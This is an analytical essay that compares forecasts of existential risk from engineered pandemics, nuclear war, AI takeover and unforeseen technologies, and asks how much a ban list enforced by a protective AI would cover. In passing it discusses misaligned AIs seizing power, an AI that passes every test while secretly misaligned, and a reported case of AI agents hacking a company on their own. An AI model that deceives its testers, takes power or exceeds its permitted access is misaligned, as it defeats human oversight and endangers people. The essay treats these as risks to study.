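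The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters on the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

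A good test score doesn't guarantee an ability to do the work. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with access to the internet alone, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Those percentages represent only about five and four people, respectively, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models, but its results make a very large one unlikely.

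Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict these results. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would succeed. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

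The trial may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. This evidently contributed to the novices' failure, which many people had attributed to a lack of hands-on experience that no chatbot can supply. Bad advice is becoming less of a problem, since models from 2026 were more accurate.

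Trained biologists may also be more important to watch than novices, because they already have the practical skill and can recognise bad advice. In 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This shows that people with relevant training are using these systems for dangerous work, though not that any of them intended harm.

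None of this research measures extinction risk directly. Covid killed more than 25 million people by Ord's count, over 250 times as many as an outbreak that kills 100,000. If AI mainly helps unskilled people copy known diseases, it will make outbreaks of that smaller size more common without much changing the chance of extinction. AI would raise that chance far more if it helped experts design worse diseases.

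If AI multiplied every engineered-pathogen risk by five, as the 2025 experts' answers suggest it would, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens would rise from 0.8% to 4%, the same as their figure for nuclear weapons. Their estimate for extinction would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, still below the 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The list's share of extinction risk would rise from 8% to 12%. The same multiplier shouldn't apply to Ord's 3.3%, because he already assumed dangerous biology would become much easier.

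The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to suppose that AI let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus. The experts put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% in that case, up from a baseline of 0.3%. They put it at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. These two ordinary safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but not the baseline risk.

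### Whether the survivors would recover

Nobody has asked a large panel of forecasters how often a catastrophe would lead to permanent collapse, and history provides little evidence. The Black Death killed more than a quarter of Europe's people, and European civilisation continued. Epidemics after 1492 killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, and many of those societies never recovered, but they also faced conquest by outsiders. A worldwide disaster would leave no outsiders to conquer the survivors or help them.

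A nuclear war would destroy cities, mostly in the north, and might ruin harvests for years, but some southern countries could keep their governments and industries. Survival there would depend on food. Researchers have begun to plan for this. For example, *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* designs balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. Such plans would work much better if some trade and industry continued.

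A pandemic would leave buildings, machines and fields intact, but it could reach every country. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a scenario by Gopal and colleagues in which disease disrupts food, water, power and policing so badly that civilisation collapses. The collapse might kill more people than the disease. Survivors would have the physical resources they needed to rebuild but too few people who knew how to use them, and they might also have to live with the disease.

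Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a biological attack that killed more than 5 billion people would have a one in ten chance of eventually leading to extinction, partly through the breakdown of society. If a quarter of the nuclear catastrophes in the superforecasters' 4% were that severe, the same rule would put the risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, which matches Ord's estimate. Both the quarter and the tenth are guesses, but the result shows that Ord's figure doesn't require unusual assumptions about what happens to the last survivors.

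On the superforecasters' figures, permanent collapse could easily contribute more to existential risk than extinction does. If 2% of catastrophes from the listed hazards led to permanent collapse, the existential risk from the list would more than double. The experts' extinction figures are much higher, so about 16% of catastrophes would have to lead to permanent collapse to double the risk.

### Which hazard carries the benefit of the list

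Counting permanent collapse also affects which technology matters more. It adds more to the risk from nuclear war than to the risk from engineered pathogens, because forecasters think a nuclear catastrophe is several times as likely. The table assumes that humanity is equally likely to recover from either catastrophe. Ord's figures already include collapse.

| Assumptions | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pandemics | Larger part of the list's risk |
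|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.1% | 3.3% | Pandemics, 97% |
| Superforecasters, extinction only | 0.074% | 0.01% | Nuclear, 88% |
| Superforecasters, 5% chance of no recovery | 0.27% | 0.05% | Nuclear, 85% |
| The same, with five times the pathogen risk | 0.27% | 0.25% | Nuclear, 52% |
| Experts, extinction only | 0.55% | 1% | Pandemics, 65% |
| Experts, 5% chance of no recovery | 0.92% | 1.1% | Pandemics, 54% |
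| Experts, 10% chance of no recovery | 1.3% | 1.2% | Nuclear, 52% |

By the experts' figures, the two technologies switch rank once the chance of no recovery passes about 8%, so someone who accepts those figures and puts the chance near 8% should care about both almost equally. So should a superforecaster who is slightly pessimistic about recovery and thinks AI has made biology five times as dangerous. For either person, a list that left out one of the technologies would lose about half its value.

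Ord's ranking of engineered pandemics above nuclear war is much harder to reverse. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 4%, more than four in five such catastrophes would have to end humanity's prospects for the risk from nuclear war to match his estimate for engineered pandemics. For someone who accepts his table, a large error about nuclear winter would not change the value of the list very much, but an error about what future biologists will be able to make would change it greatly.

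## How much of the risk comes from AI, and how much would remain beside a working protective AI?

AI is the largest entry in Ord's table and in the tournament's extinction forecasts. It makes up 53% of Ord's summed risk, half of the domain experts' total and 38% of the superforecasters'. The list's share of the total therefore depends heavily on what people include in their AI figures, and also on how much AI risk would remain once someone had built a working protective AI.

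### What forecasters count as AI risk

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned" AI might cover any of the five cases in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*: AI that schemes against its operators, honest mistakes, misuse, mistaken human values and side effects. Ord concentrates on scheming AI because he thinks the most plausible existential risk from AI is that a system seizes control of the future. But he also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing more power to AI systems.

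Aird couldn't tell whether Ord's 10% covers all five items on his list or only some. He tentatively thinks that scheming, mistakes, misuse and mistaken values all matter, and that none outweighs the other three combined. If he is right, and Ord's 10% covers only scheming AI, the full AI risk is at least 20%. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war would then make up at most 12% of Ord's summed risk, compared with 18% on the published figures.

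The tournament's extinction question left out a takeover that most people survive. But it didn't require the AI to have goals of its own, so forecasters could count an extinction caused by terrorists who used AI to design a virus.

### How often a takeover would end in extinction

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance that everyone would die, and that on average about half of the people alive would die.

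Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. AIs in complete control might build so much industry that they boiled the oceans or took the planet apart for materials. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a very weak wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough for the AIs to do it.

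He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a weak wish of this kind, either from their training or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a weak wish would not be enough, for instance because rival AIs were racing one another. After allowing for the possibility of stronger motives, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people and about 5% for deaths during the takeover itself, for a total of roughly 25%.

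The 85% figure matters most. A commenter who accepted the general argument gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little. In his view, developers who could give an AI any real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. If so, most takeovers would end in extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic. In a reply to Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he put the chance that humanity would survive this century after losing power to AI above 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more.

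Ord counts a permanent takeover as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives it, but the 3% estimate from the tournament's AI experts covers only extinction. If every extinction from AI follows a takeover, and one takeover in four ends in extinction (Greenblatt's ratio), the experts' 3% implies a 12% chance of takeover. That is close to Ord's 10%, so Ord and the experts may agree about AI much more than they seem to when 10% is compared with 3%.

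For the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, the same ratio implies a takeover risk of about 1.5%. Adding the takeovers that people survive would raise their total from 1% to about 2.1%, and the list's share would fall from 8% to 4%. If 5% of catastrophes short of extinction led to permanent collapse, counting those as well would raise the share to about 13%.

### Takeover by people who control AI

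A small group could also seize power with AI that does exactly what it is told. Hutchinson describes longtermists, who prioritise the very long-run future, as now worrying less about extinction and more about this kind of takeover. One reason is that alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, since AI models can now often work out what people want from a short, vague request. AI has also improved quickly enough to outpace governments, but gradually enough for ambitious people to see what is coming and make plans. She adds that the American federal government seems less willing to restrain AI companies than she would have expected.

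Hutchinson isn't sure how far to follow the trend. Attempts to shape the distant future usually fail, and dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. Advanced technology might remove that limit by letting rulers live indefinitely, but it might also upset the balance of power again. She also suspects some people, including herself, are partly following the general mood.

People at the February 2026 summit on existential security agreed more strongly on the need for extra work on takeover by people than on any other danger. They leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. MacAskill estimates that ten to a hundred times as much money and labour goes into AI safety as into preventing takeover by people, so extra work on the latter could do more good even if the risk is smaller. These preferences therefore don't imply that participants thought takeover by people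 was more likely.

Takeover by people is hard to place in a table of risks. A forecaster could count it as misuse of AI or as a dystopia, which Ord includes among "other" human-made dangers. The tournament's extinction question would exclude most of it, because people who seize power usually have reasons to keep other people alive.

### Opinion in late 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He puts the chance at about even if AI development continues as fast as possible. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he meant that AI systems would make the decisions and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He thinks it is reasonably likely that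 many people would die.

Christiano, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

Christiano estimates the risk of takeover, while others estimate the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance that humanity will die out within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). By Greenblatt's ratio, that would imply a takeover risk above 40%, so Hubinger and Christiano may hold similar views.

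An estimate can change meaning as people repeat it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, gives 10–20%, but calls such estimates wild guesses in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

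Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, isn't worried about extinction at all. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun blames such incidents on badly designed containment and considers them entirely preventable (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the idea of AI as an existential threat and see it as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025).

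The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and poses many risks, but not extinction by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he complains that nobody has carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing everyone. His objection is much stronger against Hubinger's claim than against Christiano's, because AIs could take over without killing everyone.

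Large panels of forecasters give much lower figures than Christiano and Hubinger. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, compared with 0.35% and 5% among the tournament's AI experts in 2022. Superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median of 2.4% by 2100, up only slightly from 2.13% in 2022 despite four years of rapid progress in AI.

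Such low figures aren't necessarily reassuring. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the last 18 months of AI progress in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

If Christiano is right, the list covers almost none of the risk over the next few years. If Ord's non-AI risks are spread evenly over the century, the listed hazards pose a risk of about 0.1% over three years. That is 0.2% of the total if the risk of AI takeover is 50%, and 1% if it is 10%. If LeCun is right that AI poses almost no existential risk, the list covers 38% of what remains in Ord's table.

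### If a protective AI already works

The published estimates describe a world without a protective AI, but a limited mandate can take effect only in a world where somebody has built one that works. Let q be the AI risk still ahead in that world, as a fraction of the published AI figure. In Ord's table, the listed hazards add up to 3.43%, and everything except AI adds up to 8.99%, so:

list's share of summed risk = 3.43 ÷ (8.99 + 10q)

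The table also shows the same calculation for the tournament's extinction forecasts, using the stated totals.

| q | Ord | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 14% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 34% |
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| 2 | 12% | 6% | 17% |

The superforecasters' share stays low even if AI risk disappears, because the sources they forecast separately account for less than half of their total, and the rest remains whatever happens with AI.

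If the risks in Ord's table are independent, blocking the listed hazards lowers total risk by 2.9 percentage points when q is 1 and by 3.2 points when q is 0. The share of risk removed rises much more, mainly because total risk before blocking falls from 17.8% to 8.7%.

### Why q can be greater than 1

The published estimates of AI risk include the possibility that nobody builds very capable AI in the period. Having a protective AI rules that out. Ord's 10% implies a risk of about 20% if very capable AI is built, which gives a q of 2 before adjusting for the fact that one of the AIs works as intended.

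In their survey after the tournament, the organisers asked about the risk of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI here means AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as much. They also asked about "transformative AI", which they defined as world output in one year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%. Hadshar gives the medians alongside the same people's earlier forecasts.

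| Forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The later questions covered extinction from any cause, but at face value, AGI multiplies the risk by about four on the superforecasters' figures and by three on the experts'. For q to fall below 1, a working protective AI would then have to eliminate more than three-quarters of the AI risk on the superforecasters' figures, more than two-thirds on the experts', and more than half on Ord's.

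This correction is probably smaller for newer forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI, defined somewhat differently, would exist before 2100. A forecaster who agrees, and who sees no AI risk without AGI, should put the risk if AGI arrives only a quarter higher than their overall estimate.

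### What would make q high or low

One aligned AI doesn't make anyone else's AI safe. Christiano worries that if a careful company slowed down, a rival could steal its models or methods and race ahead. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he said that very unsophisticated intruders had recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. He thinks fixing this would take at least months, and possibly a year.

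It is unclear whether badly behaved AIs would then outcompete well-behaved ones. The researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that uncooperative AIs will probably spread more successfully. Researchers at EleutherAI who built a mathematical model of this competition treat the question as open, and their central estimate gives neither kind an advantage.

Later AI systems are another reason to expect a high q, because a method that works on the first protective AI may fail on a much more capable one. Christiano told Patel that better ways of grading AI systems' work would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If people kept building more capable AI after the protective AI was deployed, they would face that problem with each new system.

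People could also be wrong about whether the protective AI is aligned. If an AI that passed every test still had a one in ten chance of being secretly misaligned, and would take over if it was, that alone would add as much risk as Ord's entire estimate for AI.

On the other hand, the first aligned AI would show that alignment is possible, and other developers could copy the method if its makers shared it. Some of the tournament's forecasters argued that AI systems would help with safety research, and an aligned AI more capable than any human researcher could help a great deal. If the protective AI arrived late in the century, after several generations of safe systems, much of the danger would already have passed.

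These reasons apply mainly to scheming and honest mistakes. They are much less reassuring about people who use AI to seize power, because an obedient, very capable AI is what such people would need. As a rough illustration, suppose that six of Ord's ten percentage points come from scheming and mistakes, and four from everything else. If a working protective AI halved the first six and left the other four unchanged, q would be 0.7 and the list's share would be 21%.

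A world that has aligned a very capable AI may also be more careful than most about pandemics and nuclear weapons. The listed hazards would then be smaller than in Ord's table, and the list's share would be lower than the formula gives.

### Adding AI to the list

If the risks in Ord's table are independent, eliminating engineered pandemics and nuclear war would remove 16% of the total risk. Eliminating AI risk as well would remove 69%, lowering the total from 17.8% to 5.5%. A simpler method is to divide the listed risks by the stated total. By that method, adding AI raises the list's share of extinction risk from 8% to 46% in superforecasters' estimates and from 26% to 76% in experts' estimates.

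These figures assume that the ban would prevent every kind of AI catastrophe. If half of Ord's AI risk came from dangers that the ban didn't cover, such as an obedient AI serving a would-be dictator, the share removed would be 43%.

The benefit of adding AI to the list also depends on q. If q is 0.5, adding AI raises the share of existential risk removed from 23% to 59%, assuming a complete ban and independent risks. If q is 0, adding AI has no benefit because no AI risk remains.

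By Ord's figures, even a complete ban on dangerous AI would leave a 5.5% risk of existential catastrophe, about 60% of it from unforeseen dangers.

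## How much of the risk comes from technologies nobody has foreseen?

In Ord's table, unforeseen dangers carry a 1 in 30 risk, the same as engineered pandemics, and no fixed list can cover them. This is the hardest part of the total to estimate because it depends on which dangerous technologies remain undiscovered.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial inventions, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

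Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

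Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis has no date, so someone could accept it and still expect no black ball for several centuries. It also concerns devastation that humanity might survive. It therefore doesn't provide an estimate of existential risk this century.

In Type 1 of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly attempt it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A list could name this bomb, but enforcing the ban would mean watching everybody, because the ingredients are in every home. A ban works much better if the weapon needs something rare, as real nuclear weapons do. Nielsen (2023) calculates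 in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. Real nuclear bombs are hard to make because of the material they need, and nobody could have known that before working out the physics.

Type 2a covers technologies that give powerful states strong reasons to cause destruction. Nuclear deterrence works partly because submarines can survive a surprise attack and strike back. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have expected to survive, and fear of the other side striking first could have been enough to start a war. A ban on nuclear weapons would remove this danger if an AI could enforce it against governments. But Bostrom thinks swarms of killer drones or new manufacturing methods might create the same incentives, and a ban on nuclear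 weapons wouldn't cover them.

In Bostrom's Type 2b, a great many people each do a little harm, as in his example of much worse global warming. There is no weapon to ban, and the harmful acts are ordinary.

Type 0 is an accident that nobody foresees. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet, which physicists consider extraordinarily unlikely. He also describes how Edward Teller worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues' calculations correctly ruled out. In 1954, however, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake about the atmosphere could have killed everyone at the first nuclear test. A ban can prevent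 such an accident only if someone suspects the danger before the first trial.

A list of banned devices is therefore useful mainly against Types 1 and 2a, and only once somebody has identified the device. Some black balls might not be devices, since Bostrom also counts ideologies and ways of organising institutions as technologies.

### Ord's direct judgement

Ord's 1 in 30 is a judgement about the whole category. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised that Ord rated unforeseen dangers about 33 times as risky as nuclear war, but he added that he had thought little about the subject and had no particular reason to go higher or lower. Fodor (2020) notes that unforeseen and "other" human-made dangers make up most of Ord's risk outside AI and engineered pandemics, but he criticises the estimates for AI and pandemics instead. The estimate for unforeseen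 dangers has had much less scrutiny than its size deserves.

Bostrom suggests that if a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, it might be about equally likely to let them kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On that guess, one such technology in five could cause extinction. As a rough check, this route alone would produce a risk of 1 in 30 only if there were about a one in six chance that such a technology appears this century and somebody uses it to the full. That seems high, but other types of vulnerability would add to the risk, as would permanent collapse after a less deadly attack.

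The list's share of Ord's summed risk could change more if his estimate for unforeseen dangers is too low than if it is too high. The share would rise from 18% to 22% if no such dangers existed, but would fall to 7% if they were ten times as likely as he thinks.

### The unexplained half of the superforecasters' total

Subtracting the risk of known hazards from the total risk may give a less personal estimate. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, while their medians for the separate hazards add up to 0.47%. If the remaining 0.53% were their estimate for everything the organisers didn't ask about, those other dangers would account for more than half of all extinction risk. Even then, some of that risk would come from dangers people already know about, such as climate change and nanotechnology.

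The forecasts for other dates and outcomes, which Hadshar lists, make this reading hard to believe.

| Superforecasters' forecast | Stated total | Sum of separate hazards | Unexplained part of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0015% | 85% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.3% | 0.041% | 86% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.47% | 53% |
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 9.05% | 7.98% | 12% |

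The unexplained share of the risk is much larger for 2030 than for 2100, although new technologies take time to arrive and should account for the smallest share in the near future. Few of these forecasters can have believed in 2022 that most of the extinction risk over the next eight years came from things nobody had thought of. The organisers asked about pathogens only for 2100, but that can't explain the gap for 2050, because 82% would remain unexplained even if the century's whole pathogen risk fell before then. For global catastrophe, the experts' separate medians add up to more than their total, so subtracting them would leave a negative risk from everything else.

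A likelier explanation is that medians for separate hazards don't add up to the median total, whereas means add up to the mean total if the same people answer every question consistently.

In Grilo's figures, which combine superforecasters and experts, the medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural disasters add up to 50% of the median total, while the means add up to 90% of the mean total. He had no data on pathogens, which could account for part of the remaining 10%. A few very pessimistic forecasters largely determine the means, so a forecaster with a low total could still attribute most of it to unknown dangers. But the tournament gives no good evidence that forecasters in general did so.

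*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a conference survey, gives a smaller remainder. Its medians for separate hazards add up to about 16.6%, compared with a total of 19%, which leaves 13% of the total unexplained. These are medians too, so the remainder is no more reliable. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more weight when it is listed separately, which would make people underrate dangers nobody has listed.

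### What earlier lists would have missed

Another approach is to ask how well people in the past could have written such a list. The table compares lists that well-informed people might have drawn up in 1935, 1970 and 2008 with the dangers in Ord's table. The 1935 and 1970 lists are reconstructions, and the 2008 list follows the survey.

| Year | Likely entries | Important omissions | Part of Ord's summed risk covered |
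|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Poison gas, germ warfare, bombing of cities | Nuclear weapons, AI | At most 18% |
| 1970 | Nuclear and biological weapons | AI, nanotechnology | 18% |
| 2008 | Nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, AI, nanotechnology | Mirror life | 71% to 81% |

A list of dangerous technologies drawn up in 1935 would probably have included germ warfare, whose use the Geneva Protocol had banned ten years earlier, but not nuclear weapons. In a September 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". According to Bostrom, Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk in annoyance and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard then tried to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about it, so he had good reason not to tell anyone compiling such a list that Rutherford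 was wrong.

Technical training didn't always help people predict whether a new technology would work. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted during the Second World War that the atomic bomb would never go off.

By 1970 nuclear weapons were an obvious choice for a list of technologies to police, although military planners still largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter. AI was much less obvious. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, but few people who worried about weapons would have listed them. The 1970 list is essentially the short list that people now propose for a protective AI, which covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If Ord is right, it would have left out more than four-fifths of the risk people faced fifty years later.

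The high score for 2008 isn't very impressive, because Ord belonged to the same small research community as the survey's organisers, and his table partly repeats their beliefs.

The rate at which new dangers have appeared gives another rough estimate. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, AI, molecular nanotechnology and mirror life have all become serious concerns since 1935. At that rate of about five in 90 years, five or six more would appear over the next century. Each would need to carry a risk of about 0.6% for the total to match Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers. That is six times his estimate for nuclear war but less than a fifth of his estimate for engineered pandemics, so the 1 in 30 looks reasonable beside his other figures.

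The count could mislead in either direction. A danger discovered in 2110 would have little time to cause a catastrophe by 2120. The technologies counted are also ones that people came to fear, and none has yet caused an existential catastrophe. If people have exaggerated the known dangers, a forecast based on them will exaggerate the unknown ones too.

### Nanotechnology, a danger that faded

Molecular nanotechnology would build objects by placing individual molecules precisely. *Existential risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists it with machine intelligence as a leading new threat, and Bostrom named the same pair when he discussed the 2008 conference, according to EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks*. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, Phoenix and Treder (2008) saw no global danger in most nanoscale work, but thought molecular manufacturing might pose several global risks with a high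 probability.

Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey gave a median 25% chance that nanotechnology weapons would kill at least a million people before 2100, a 10% chance that they would kill a billion, and a 5% chance that they would cause human extinction. They gave a 0.5% chance of extinction through a nanotechnology accident.

The concern has since faded. In their 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list nuclear weapons, AI and engineered biology as the new threats from powerful technology. One team in the tournament mentioned "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything around it, but noted that Eric Drexler, who made the idea famous, had moved away from it.

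Experts can foresee a technology and still have little idea how dangerous it is. Their 2008 list gave over a quarter of all extinction risk to molecular manufacturing, which hardly anyone now ranks near the top, although nobody has shown it to be impossible or safe. The true risk from what they left out could easily have been larger than it seemed.

### Mirror life, a danger that arrived late

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms from all known life. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists publicly warned about them, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*.

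Nobody suggested this danger in the 2008 survey, judging by Sandberg and Bostrom's summary of the extra risks that respondents wrote in. The additions ranged from totalitarian world government to microbes brought back from space, and some people wrote "unknowable threats".

As of November 2026, nobody has created mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, says scientists might be able to do so in the next 10 to 30 years. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says pretty much everyone agrees that creating it would be a very bad idea. But what to forbid is still unsettled, because mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines and researchers have to decide where useful chemistry ends and work towards a living cell begins. *How Seriously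 Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict the riskier research. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that there may also be a way to detect mirror organisms.

Whether a ban on engineered pathogens would cover mirror bacteria depends on its wording. Someone might make them for medicine or out of curiosity, with no intention of infecting anyone, and they could do harm without spreading from person to person. A ban on organisms designed to cause disease would miss them. A broader ban on any engineered organism that could cause mass death would cover them, but only if the AI enforcing it worked out the danger for itself.

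Ord's table, the tournament and the 2008 survey give no separate figure for mirror life, so nobody can say how much it adds to the total. It does show that whether a risk counts as unforeseen depends on when the list is written. People writing a list in 2008 would have missed mirror life, but biologists raised the alarm well before anyone could build it. Identifying such a danger moves its risk out of the unforeseen category, but the total stays the same until somebody acts to reduce it.

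### Are such technologies likely?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, he says he has not seen data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who found that the deadliness of weapons rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

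This is a good reason to doubt that Type 1 dangers are growing steadily. It is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, since a graph of explosives drawn in 1940 would not have predicted Hiroshima. It also has little bearing on arms races, physics accidents or the combined effects of ordinary behaviour, because these don't require small groups to become more powerful.

Hanson also worries that reasoning from extreme but unlikely cases leads to bad policy, and he mentions the poor response to extreme nanotechnology scenarios as a case worth studying. Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach a technology that makes its destruction nearly inevitable. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. Someone who accepts the friendly view could still expect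 some unforeseen risk, because a technology can be dangerous without making disaster nearly inevitable.

### Can anyone search the urn in advance?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that inventions don't arrive at random. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how they connect, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that researchers could identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands how the main groups of parts work together. Engineers already study devices that known physics allows but nobody can build yet.

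Ćirković considers the objection that the map of future technology would be far too complicated, and that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge. He answers that people have often called things impossible that soon became routine. Orville Wright, for example, said no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. But such examples also count against the map, because if an inventor of the aeroplane couldn't foresee what aeroplanes would soon do, the mapmakers will make similar mistakes.

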